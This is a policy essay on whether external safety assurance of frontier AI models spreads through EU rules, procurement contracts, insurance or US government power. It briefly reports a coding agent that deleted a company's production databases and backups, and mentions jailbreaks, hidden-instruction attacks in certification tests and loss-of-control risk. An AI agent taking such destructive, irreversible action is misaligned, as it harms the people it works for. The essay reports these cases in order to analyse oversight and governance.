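Governments outside the EU may adopt its rules for several reasons. They may think the rules are good, or encounter them in international bodies where the EU promotes them. The EU can also tie the rules to trade. And where companies already follow EU rules in their home country, a similar law there costs them little extra, so their government has less reason not to pass one. Siegmann and Anderljung expected copying mainly from the EU's close trading partners, and more from China than from the United States.

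| Forecast in 2022 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-risk products: de facto spread likely for some | Untested; the duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Foundation models: de facto spread possible, perhaps through later amendments | The final Act has specific duties for them, in force since August 2025 and enforceable since August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI: modest chance that companies do so worldwide | Too early; the duty began in August 2026, and older systems had until 2 December to mark AI-made content |
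| The United States unlikely to make stricter rules than the EU | Holds for federal law; Illinois will require a yearly outside audit that the EU does not |

The high-risk forecast was the most detailed, but nobody can check it yet because the duties have been postponed. The wait could continue well after they begin. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already on sale by then falls under the Act only if the maker later changes its design significantly. A company could therefore sell an old hiring tool for years without meeting the duties. For the same reason, the pressure that such products were expected to put on the underlying models will be slow to arrive.

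That leaves foundation models, about which Siegmann and Anderljung were least definite. Anderljung has since contributed to the outcome as a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the Code's safety and security chapter.

### What the Code requires on outside testing

The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", roughly the dangers that come with the highest capabilities and can spread widely through the EU market. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer must finish its assessment before putting the model on the market and send the AI Office a detailed Model Report.

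Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to testing it in-house. Where appropriate, evaluators should see the model's internal signals and written reasoning, and should get the version with the fewest safeguards, because testing a model that refuses every dangerous question shows little about what it could do if someone got round the refusals. Evaluators also need enough computing power and time, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests. The developer may not store or study the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without the evaluators' express permission.

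There are two exemptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on sale before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have been through the full assessment itself. The developer then has to show three things about the new model:

1. It foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
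2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
3. It knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The exemption applies to each risk separately. If a new model is much better at hacking but no better at biology, the developer may need outsiders only for the hacking tests. A cheaper, smaller model will often qualify for the exemption, while a model that outperforms all earlier ones generally should not. However, the developer itself decides whether a model qualifies, and only has to justify that decision to the AI Office.

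The second exemption applies when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator despite starting to look early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer may then release the model without an outside test, provided it allows for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Qualified evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk and proper security. Few organisations have both, so developers could end up using this exemption often.

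The final Code is weaker than some people wanted. The European think tank interface proposed requiring outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no suitable assessor. The final Code includes a version of that exemption and adds the one for similar models. The Decoder reported that the first draft had named the AI Office as a possible tester of models before their release.

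Outside scrutiny is supposed to continue once the model is on sale. Unless the model counts as similarly safe, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. These protections would help an evaluator anywhere who depends on a developer's goodwill, but the Code doesn't oblige the developer to offer them to someone testing a model that it doesn't sell in Europe.

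These requirements do not amount to an audit of the whole company. The chapter concentrates on the model and mentions outside auditors only "if available". It requires more access to the model than the lowest level on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, but the Code does not require an auditor to interview staff or check whether they ignore company policies. Most of the results are shared only between the developer and the AI Office. Developers must publish summaries of their Model Reports only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A Brazilian bank might therefore buy a safer model because of the Code but be unable to read the reasons for considering it safe.

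### Who has signed, and what the Commission can do

In September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews (2025) had counted 26 first signatories a year earlier. The safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models, so the total number of signatories matters less. xAI signed only that chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

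Meta refused to sign, arguing that the rules would hold back new products and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI", Euronews reported. Three leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, are also missing from the list of signatories. A company that doesn't sign is still subject to the AI Act, but it doesn't get the legal certainty that signing brings, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

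It's less clear whether Meta has to use outside evaluators. Virkkunen says the Act itself requires them for very capable models. Meta could reply that the detailed duty appears only in a voluntary code it never signed. If the Commission accepts something less from Meta, outside testing will look like a voluntary promise, and the developers that made it will have a reason to drop it.

Developers had a year to adjust before the Commission could enforce their duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, get access to a model and evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Wilson Sonsini (2026) put the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, around a hundred times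 the highest penalty under the Illinois law.

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps its formal powers for cases where the dialogues fail. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the supervision before August was very cooperative.

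In late August the AI Office sent its first official requests for information, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says that one set covered independent external evaluations. This gives the office a direct way to find out who tests the models and on what terms. On 11 September, after the agent incidents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports that by November every company had answered the August requests and the office was still analysing the replies. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how they had changed their practices since the incidents.

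The Commission has shown that it will ask about outside testing, but not yet that it will punish a developer for doing too little. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to back full enforcement, which suggests that the groups aren't sure it will happen. A recall would be the real test of Bradford's argument, because the developer would have to choose between fixing the model for everyone and losing the European market.

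### Whether developers have changed what they do outside Europe

Two surveys allow a rough comparison of developers' safety practices before and after the Code's start. In July 2025, AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* found that several companies had published no safety framework. Companies were inconsistent in publishing model cards, which describe new models, and many cards left out safety tests altogether. Four months later, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) still found several developers without a public framework. Some of the published frameworks did not mention audits, while one required regular outside audits of the developer's security.

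This doesn't look like a sudden change, but that is only weak evidence against the EU's influence, because four months is a short time and the Commission had accepted that signatories might need a while to put the Code fully into practice. Neither survey shows why a company wrote what it did. Finding the Code cited in a developer's framework wouldn't help much either, because signatories have to send their frameworks to the AI Office and would naturally refer to the Code there, whatever they did for customers in other countries.

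The Code seems to have become a benchmark for developers. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the external testing of eight developers with the Code's requirements, including four that have not signed it (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba). Siegmann and Anderljung expected the EU's rules to be influential partly because they would offer the first working definition of trustworthy AI. A journalist or a customer in India can now ask why a model got less testing than the Code calls for, though the developer does not have to answer.

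A simpler explanation for much of the outside testing is that developers were doing it anyway. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations since GPT-4, well before the Code existed. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, although Meta, unlike the other three, had refused to sign the Code. European law may have played some part, since Meta still has to satisfy the AI Act, but developers clearly did not have to sign the Code to let outsiders in. When OpenAI invited four research organisations to work inside the company in November 2026, it credited the White House Accord. A company under pressure from Washington has reasons to say that, but the statement is at least evidence against crediting the EU.

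American state laws explain newly published safety frameworks better than they explain increases in outside testing. California's SB 53, signed about two months after the Code came out, and New York's law both push developers towards publishing how they manage safety. A newly published framework is therefore poor evidence of a Brussels Effect, especially since the Code itself calls only for a summary, where one is needed. Neither state requires outside testing, and the Illinois law dates only from July 2026. If a developer greatly expanded its use of outside evaluators between August 2025 and the following summer, state law would be an unlikely reason, though the developer could still have been responding to customers, rivals or alarm about its own models.

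The clearest comparison available counts against the view that the EU sets the standard. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests, as an example rather than a fixed minimum, and SecureBio got four with OpenAI's model Astra before release. OpenAI may have given other evaluators longer, but a four-day outside biology test would still be surprising if the European standard had become its normal practice. AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, also uses 20 business days, which may reflect the Code's influence or evaluators' own experience of how long the work takes.

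### What would count as proof

The most convincing evidence would be a practice that the Code requires, that no American law requires, and that the developer did not follow before July 2025. For example, a developer might start giving evaluators around 20 business days and the model version with the fewest safeguards, or agree to hold back their findings for no more than 30 business days. It might also start explaining in its reports for American customers why it chose a particular evaluator. One such change could be a coincidence, but several at the same company soon after it signed would be hard to explain without the EU.

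The timing of the tests also matters. Suppose a developer launches a model in the United States in March, outside evaluators finish testing it in May, and the European launch follows in June. The developer has met the European rule, but American buyers have spent two months using a model that no outsider had finished testing. If the rule has a de facto effect elsewhere, the tests should be complete before the first launch anywhere. The evidence would be stronger still if the developer tested a model in the same way when it had no plan to sell it in Europe.

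Loosening the rules would also help show whether they are what sustains outside testing worldwide. If the Commission allowed a developer to skip outside tests for a certain kind of model, and the developer then dropped them worldwide, the European rule was probably the reason for the tests. If the developer kept the tests everywhere, it had some other reason for them.

The AI Office already holds much of the evidence needed to settle the question. The Model Reports should record which outsiders tested each model and what access they had, or why no outsiders tested it. The companies' answers to the August requests also cover outside evaluation. The office could publish the dates and terms of those tests without revealing commercial secrets, and researchers could then compare them with the dates the same models went on sale in other countries.

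## The view that large buyers and insurers can set the standard by contract

A large company can make its suppliers hire an assessor by writing the condition into its purchase contracts and no longer ordering from those that fail to meet it. In principle, such contracts could do what the EU is trying to do by law. They could work sooner, since a company can rewrite its terms every year, and they could apply to suppliers in any country.

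Suppose a bank wants software to answer its customers' questions and requires the vendor to show that an outside body has assessed the AI. The vendor can document its own procedures, but it built the software on a frontier model and knows little about how the developer tested that model. It therefore passes the requirement to the cloud platform that rents it the model, and the platform passes it to the developer. Other vendors soon ask the developer for the same thing in slightly different words. Answering each separately takes more work than getting a single assessment that all of them accept, so the developer gets one. Customers who never asked for an assessment can then rely on it too.

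### The minority rule

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, argues that a few insistent customers can decide what everyone gets, which he calls the minority rule. His best-known example, in *Skin in the Game* (2018), is kosher food. By his estimate, people who keep kosher make up less than 0.3% of the American population, yet almost all the soft drinks on sale are kosher. People who keep kosher will never drink non-kosher drinks, while everyone else will drink either kind. Making both would require separate stocks and labels, so manufacturers make only the kosher kind.

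A minority, such as buyers of kosher food, can set the standard only if it refuses every substitute and the majority doesn't mind its choice. The minority must also shop in many places, because a manufacturer could easily supply a few kosher neighbourhoods separately. And the kosher version must cost little more to make. If it cost twice as much, the manufacturer would run two production lines.

AI assurance meets some of these premises better than others. Hardly any customer would object if a developer obtained a certificate, since the product stays the same. It is much harder for buyers to refuse every substitute. A person who keeps kosher can drink water instead of an uncertified drink, but a bank that turned down every frontier model without a thorough audit might have nothing left to buy, while its competitors would keep using those models.

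### How the numbers grow or shrink along a supply chain

Supply chains can increase the influence of a minority of buyers. Suppose each supplier has four customers, matched to it at random, and adopts the standard as soon as one of them insists. If a share *p* of customers insist, the probability that none of a supplier's four customers does is (1 − *p*)⁴, so the share of suppliers that adopt the standard is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. With *p* at 5%, that share is 18.5%. Those suppliers then insist on the standard when they buy from the next tier, where the same calculation applies with *p* at 18.5%.

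If a supplier instead waits until two of its four customers insist, the share of suppliers that adopt is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ − 4*p*(1 − *p*)³, which is smaller than *p* when *p* is small.

| | One of four is enough | Two of four must insist |
|---|---|---|
| Final customers | 5% | 5% |
| First tier of suppliers | 18.5% | 1.4% |
| Second tier | 56% | 0.1% |
| Third tier | 96% | Less than 0.001% |

Under the two-customer rule, the minority grows only if it starts above about 23%. Below that, demand shrinks at each tier.

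Even the favourable column relies on generous assumptions. If half of all demands fail, because the customer backs down or accepts an excuse, a 5% share grows to only 31% by the third tier. If the customers making demands all use the same suppliers, the share stays at 5% at every tier. That could easily happen with banks, which buy a lot of software from firms that specialise in banking.

The top of the AI supply chain is also very different from a supplier with four customers, because a few developers each serve thousands. If a developer had 1,000 customers and each independently had a 1% chance of insisting on an audit, the chance that nobody would insist is about 1 in 23,000. If one request were enough, every large developer would have agreed to a thorough audit long ago. Developers evidently turn down small customers, so the revenue behind a demand matters more than the number of customers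 making it.

### What Microsoft requires of its suppliers

Microsoft has a requirement of this kind in force. Its programme covers suppliers anywhere in the world that use AI systems in their work for the company, according to its *SSPA* page. The *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (March 2026) requires firms that supply AI systems to declare every year that they meet Microsoft's rules. They also need independent assurance that they meet Section K, which covers AI, and can get it by hiring an assessor or submitting an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

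Microsoft's purchasing software blocks new work for a supplier that has not complied, and a new supplier can't start until it has. A supplier that chooses the assessment pays for it and must correct every failing before the assessor's letter goes to Microsoft. The rule applies to "publishers", which develop or control AI systems, and to "deployers", which use them. Microsoft's examples of AI systems include large language models and general-purpose models, so a frontier developer that enrolled as an ordinary supplier would apparently have to comply.

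The latest version widened the requirement but made it less demanding. Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) explains that Microsoft extended independent assurance to both publishers and deployers, but dropped a rule that suppliers must red-team their AI systems (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses) and fix what they find before deployment. Sefchick's *Microsoft DPR Version 12 Updates* (2026) interprets the removal as a move from a single test towards accountability over the system's whole life. Schellman and Sefchick's firm both carry out these assessments. Suppliers still need procedures for harmful outputs, including ways to restore an earlier version or shut a feature off. But the deleted rule was closest to what safety testers do with frontier models, and a management-system certificate is a poor replacement for it.

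The choice of assessors is also broad. An accountant, a certified ISO auditor or someone with a recognised privacy or security qualification may do the work, provided they have enough technical training and knowledge of the subject. They can check whether a firm follows its procedures, but few of them could find out whether a model will help somebody make a weapon.

Microsoft does make suppliers pass some requirements on. According to RSM, an accounting and consulting network, a 2025 version of the program obliged suppliers to sign agreements with their subcontractors that match Microsoft's data protection standards. For AI, the program guide covers assurance from the supplier itself and doesn't require a deployer to get a certificate from the developer of the model it uses. A firm that sells Microsoft a recruitment tool built on a frontier model could submit its own certificate without asking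 the developer for one, and Microsoft's demand for assurance would then not reach the developer.

### What other companies ask for

Evidence from other buyers is weaker. Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026) claims that corporate buyers, cloud customers and regulated clients increasingly ask for the certificate. It lists finance among the fields where the pressure is strongest, but names no bank whose contracts require it. Bright Defense sells help with preparing for certification, so it has an interest in describing the certificate as a requirement. But it concedes that the certificate may still be a preference rather than a standard condition in invitations to bid, and that it found no verified figure for worldwide adoption. Boston Consulting Group announced in January 2026 that it was among the first 100 organisations certified worldwide, which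 suggests that few had the certificate two years after the standard came out.

Cloud platforms are a better example of one company's certificate mattering to the next company in the supply chain. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained certification for four of its AI services in November 2024. In AWS's announcement, an executive at Snowflake, a data company that uses AWS, said the certified services gave it confidence in its supplier. Snowflake announced its own certificate in June 2025. This sequence is consistent with a standard spreading along a supply chain, but the executive's praise does not show that any contract required certification.

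ServiceNow, which sells software to large companies, shows how the chain can stop at the vendor. Its certificate covers AI tools that use its own models and other companies' models. Bright Defense advises firms seeking certification to prepare controls for their model providers, so ServiceNow may well have questioned the developers. But its customers receive a certificate about how ServiceNow manages AI, and they may see no need to ask about the underlying models.

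### Which rule AI contracts follow

AI contracts that require a management-system certificate probably resemble the first column of the table. Other customers don't mind if a developer has the certificate, the same certificate satisfies many buyers, and a single customer as large as Microsoft can make it worth having. This doesn't prove that contracts led developers to get the certificates they now hold. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025, 14 months before Microsoft's current rules, though earlier rules or other customers may have influenced Anthropic's decision.

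A thorough audit of a frontier developer looks more like the second column. The fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, which one contract with that much annual profit could cover. But the developer must also open its records and perhaps delay a launch. It will be reluctant to do this for one customer when the rest will buy without an audit, and a customer that has accepted cheap certificates from its other suppliers will find it hard to insist on one.

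Several large customers could overcome that reluctance by agreeing on the same audit and refusing alternatives. Ten banks that each used their own questionnaire would have much less effect, and each might settle for the developer's promise to pay if something goes wrong. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes AI providers that have offered customers unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales. An indemnity protects the customer's money without anyone checking the model. Because the developer bears the loss, it has a reason to run its own checks, but the public learns nothing from them.

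### What an audit is worth to the buyer

Tomei and colleagues argue that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' own checks can influence AI development by attaching a price to risk. They start from a standard formula for the value of a risky investment:

RAV = E(X) − λσ(X)

RAV is the risk-adjusted value, E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how much the return could vary, and λ measures how much the investor dislikes that variation. Suppose a hospital group expects an AI system to bring in $10 million, with a standard deviation of $8 million, and its λ is 0.5. The system is worth $6 million to the group. If an audit rules out some of the worst outcomes and cuts the standard deviation to $5 million, the value rises to $7.5 million. The group should be willing to pay up to $1.5 million more for a system with such an audit.

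The same formula helps explain why many buyers don't seek assurance. Tomei and colleagues observe that λ is low when enthusiasm for AI is high. If the hospital group's λ were 0.1, the same audit would be worth only $300,000 to it, the bottom of the range that Brundage and colleagues give for the most basic level.

A more serious problem is that E(X) counts only the buyer's own gains and losses. If the model helps a stranger attack a power grid, the hospital group loses nothing, so it has no financial reason to pay for a test of that danger. Private contracts will tend to cover errors, data leaks and lost business better than they cover harm to the public. Tomei and colleagues accept that market forces alone can't adequately protect society.

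Legal liability can narrow this gap. If the victims of the attack could successfully sue the developer or the hospital group, the defendant would have to pay for the harm, and an insurer covering that loss would want to know how likely it was. Weil and Arnold (2025), commenting on a draft report for California on frontier AI, argued that insurance probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause unless liability does too.

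### How insurers create demand

Insurers have begun by refusing to cover AI under ordinary policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001) issued optional exclusions for generative AI. It writes standard wording for most American commercial insurers. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, one of the two main forms removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims. The other leaves physical harm covered but removes cover for the claims that AI-written content is most likely to cause, such as defamation. A third form, described in National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, applies to liability for products and completed work.

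By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only allows an insurer to use the exclusion. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* names three large insurers that asked regulators for exclusions. One of them, AIG, said it had no immediate plans to apply them.

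An insurance exclusion creates demand for assurance indirectly. A software firm might find at renewal that its general policy no longer covers its chatbot and seek a separate policy, whose insurer can ask how the chatbot was tested. *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that underwriters already request bias tests, evaluation results and model cards. The firm's answers can become warranties, and the insurer may later deny a claim if they turn out to be false. This gives the firm a much stronger reason to answer accurately than a customer's questionnaire does. The firm may not need an outside assessment, though, because it or the model's developer can produce all of these documents.

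The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its insurance directly to an outside check. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). LRQA, an assessment company and AIUC partner, says AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, combines an audit of policies and safeguards with thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. This is much closer to a safety test than anything Microsoft's current rules require.

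ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The certification tests involved more than 5,000 simulations, including attempts to trick the agents with hidden instructions. The policy covers what the agents do for ElevenLabs' customers. InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* repeats the company's claim that certification let leading insurers offer such cover for the first time.

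So an assessment of this kind can already get an AI company an insurance policy it values. But the early adopters LRQA names, ElevenLabs, UiPath and Intercom, are not frontier developers on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic. AIUC-1 mainly concerns how an agent performs for the businesses that use it. To put pressure on the developer of the underlying model, insurers would have to charge more or refuse cover when nobody had audited that model. Brundage and colleagues see a start on this in AIUC's proposed underwriting standard.

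### Why insurers have limited influence over frontier developers

An insurer makes money by pooling losses that seldom happen together. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $10 million and will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all 1,000 firms instead use the same model, which has a 1% chance of failing for everyone at once, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when the model fails.

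The Decoder reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the insurance industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 linked claims from one AI provider's error. Insurers' best reason to demand audits of developers is that so many businesses rely on a few models. That is also a good reason to exclude the risk altogether, which is simpler. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) notes that some cyber policies already exclude events in which one AI failure affects many customers at once.

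The insurance on offer is small for a frontier developer. Munich Re, which insures other insurers, sells cover for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. The solar firm Wolf River Electric alone is seeking more than twice that from Google over false statements in an AI-generated search summary. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* quotes George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, as saying that the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but that nobody offers it. A developer that can't buy enough insurance has little to lose by refusing an insurer's conditions.

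Cover can also be weakest for the most autonomous systems. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS Software deleted the company's production databases and backups in nine seconds. It used a valid access token with too many permissions, and no intruder was involved. Cyber policies are generally written for break-ins, so they may not cover a loss like this. Other insurers have confirmed that their cyber policies cover security failures caused by AI, though sometimes only up to a low separate limit, such as $500,000 within a $5 million policy.

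The wording of specialist policies could still influence developers in a useful way. Some policies cover only a model the policyholder has declared in advance, used for the declared purpose. If the developer changes the model, its customers could lose their cover. That risk would give them a reason to demand notice of every important change, and perhaps a new assessment before the change takes effect.

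The Partnership on AI concludes that insurance is not "a ready-made lever" for spreading assurance, because insurers themselves need reliable assessments first. Griffin Wahl of Armilla, a company that sells AI liability insurance, agrees that methods for measuring AI risk are still maturing. In *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market* (2026), he nevertheless expects insurance and assurance to help each other grow, with assessed firms paying lower premiums and better pricing encouraging more firms to seek assessment. They disagree mostly about how soon this could start.

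Even a mature insurance market would mainly cover legal liability, which leaves out some kinds of AI risk. A firm that lost customers because of a false statement can win damages in court, but it is much harder to sue over a gradual loss of human control or a disaster that bankrupts everyone responsible. An insurer can also protect its profits without making anything safer. An employee of AIUC, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether insurers will spread good practice or help their customers escape liability through legal manoeuvres.

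People who work on assurance don't seem to see insurance as the best way to raise demand for it. At a workshop, Partnership on AI asked which measures would do most to raise demand. Of 76 respondents, 46% chose legislation, and fewer chose promoting insurance. Computer Weekly reported that people interviewed by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, similarly said companies had too little incentive to adopt assurance without regulation and liability. Some of these people would gain work from a legal mandate, so they have a personal interest in supporting one.

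### What investors have asked for

Investors could demand an audit before they invest in a developer. A private investor who leads a funding round can negotiate such a condition, but someone buying shares in a public offering can only accept the company as it is or not buy.

Anthropic's planned share offering suggests that many investors will accept uninsured AI risk. Its registration statement, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, warns that the company may be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, and that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. Despite this warning, investors reportedly placed orders for several times the shares available, though they may have found reassurance elsewhere, for example in Anthropic's safety reports.

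Developers seem to think that some investors care about safety assurance. Hindustan Times reports that insurers sell the major AI companies specialist policies that help reassure regulators and investors. Even a policy far smaller than the possible loss shows that an outsider has examined the risk and agreed to cover part of it. Insurers often base such policies on simulations of how often a model makes mistakes, which amounts to a limited audit. Such an audit could miss dangers that matter little to the insurer, such as misuse that would cause harm far above the policy's limit.

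### Developers with few customers to lose

All these kinds of pressure depend on a developer wanting something from the other party. Brundage and colleagues, who support private demand for audits, warn that some developers don't prioritize business customers or even releasing products. They cite Safe Superintelligence Inc., an AI company that could build a very capable model without selling anyone access to it, so there would be no customer with a contract to cancel. Even a developer with many customers may keep its most capable models for internal use, where contract terms that cover only the purchased product would not apply.

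Brundage and colleagues also doubt that markets will discipline companies whose investors don't expect profits for years. Such a company can afford to lose cautious customers if cutting corners gives it an advantage. A developer that pays for a good audit has a cost that less careful rivals avoid. It might recover some of that cost through sales, but only from buyers who can tell a credible audit from a superficial one.

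More demand could make this worse in the short run. If many buyers insisted on thorough audits next year, there would be too few qualified auditors, and Brundage and colleagues warn that asking for the impossible encourages corner-cutting. They expect insurance to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI, and much less with the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They regard direct legal mandates as a hedge in case market forces are too weak, but one that could also burden developers without making anyone safer.

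## The view that the developers' home government decides

A developer with nothing to sell can ignore customers and insurers, but not the government of the country where its staff and computers are. For most frontier developers, that country is the United States. The federal government can forbid a company to export a model or give foreigners access to it, and could try to restrict release at home or even training. It is also a very large customer.

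On this view, the EU and private buyers influence developers only as far as the home government allows. A company that dislikes a European rule can give up its European sales. Moving its engineers and data centres out of the United States would be far harder, and export controls might stop it from taking its models along. The home government can also regulate models that a company uses only internally, which purchase contracts seldom cover. But it has this power only over its own companies. DeepSeek and Alibaba are under Chinese jurisdiction, so even a very strict American regime would not cover part of the industry.

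### The June order and its voluntary tests

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It tells officials to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Officials must also design a voluntary scheme under which a developer can:

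- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it;
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order adds that nothing in this section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

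Thirty days is about 21 business days, roughly the period that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for outside tests. Other buyers would learn much less from the American tests, however, because these cover only cyber capabilities and officials share the results with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The assessor is independent of the developers, but hardly independent of some of their biggest customers, which belong to the same government.

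Developers had a lot of influence over the order's terms. Tillipman (2026), in *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, writes that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it began, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later Trump signed a version that cut the access period from 90 days to 30. The Washington Times (2026) reports that press accounts attributed the opposition to Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, while OpenAI reportedly supported the order. After the signing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

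The government was testing frontier models before the order. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into practice. In the short run, the new scheme probably reduced what a bank or a foreign government could learn from American testing.

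### How one letter took Claude Fable 5 off the market

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans, and kept older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 available.

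The government published neither the letter nor its reasons. Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reports that Anthropic described the problem as narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has fairly regularly sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but shutting out every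 foreign national in the world had no precedent.

The restriction ended almost as suddenly as it began. The Commerce Department authorised release to named trusted partners, and on 30 June it terminated the directive, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026). Under the letter of that date, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic no longer needs a licence to export either family of models.

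This suspension is the best evidence for the view that the home government decides. No customer, insurer or foreign regulator has removed a frontier model from sale worldwide, and the European Commission has so far only talked about recalls. The suspension may also have cost Anthropic a lot. If a new model earns most of its profit in its first six months, 18 days is about a tenth of that period.

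The episode is much weaker evidence that the government can set a standard. The letter contained no request for an outside assessment and, as far as outsiders could tell, no test that Anthropic or a competitor could pass next time. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in statute.

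### Whether the voluntary tests became a licence

Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump White House and contributed to its AI Action Plan, thinks the June order effectively made government approval compulsory. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written later that month, he cites the withdrawal of Fable and reports that OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. His main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. An official who has no criteria to apply and fears being blamed for a disaster will refuse every request.

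Ball describes several drawbacks of this. Developers recover much of the cost of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that American companies can sell to the whole world. Developers need large numbers of real users to find out which safeguards work. If only a few large organisations can use the best models, those models will mostly help people who are already powerful. Ball regards the worries about catastrophic risk as legitimate, and he isn't against government action as such. His essay carries a note that it doesn't give OpenAI's views, which suggests a connection to a company that stood to lose from delays.

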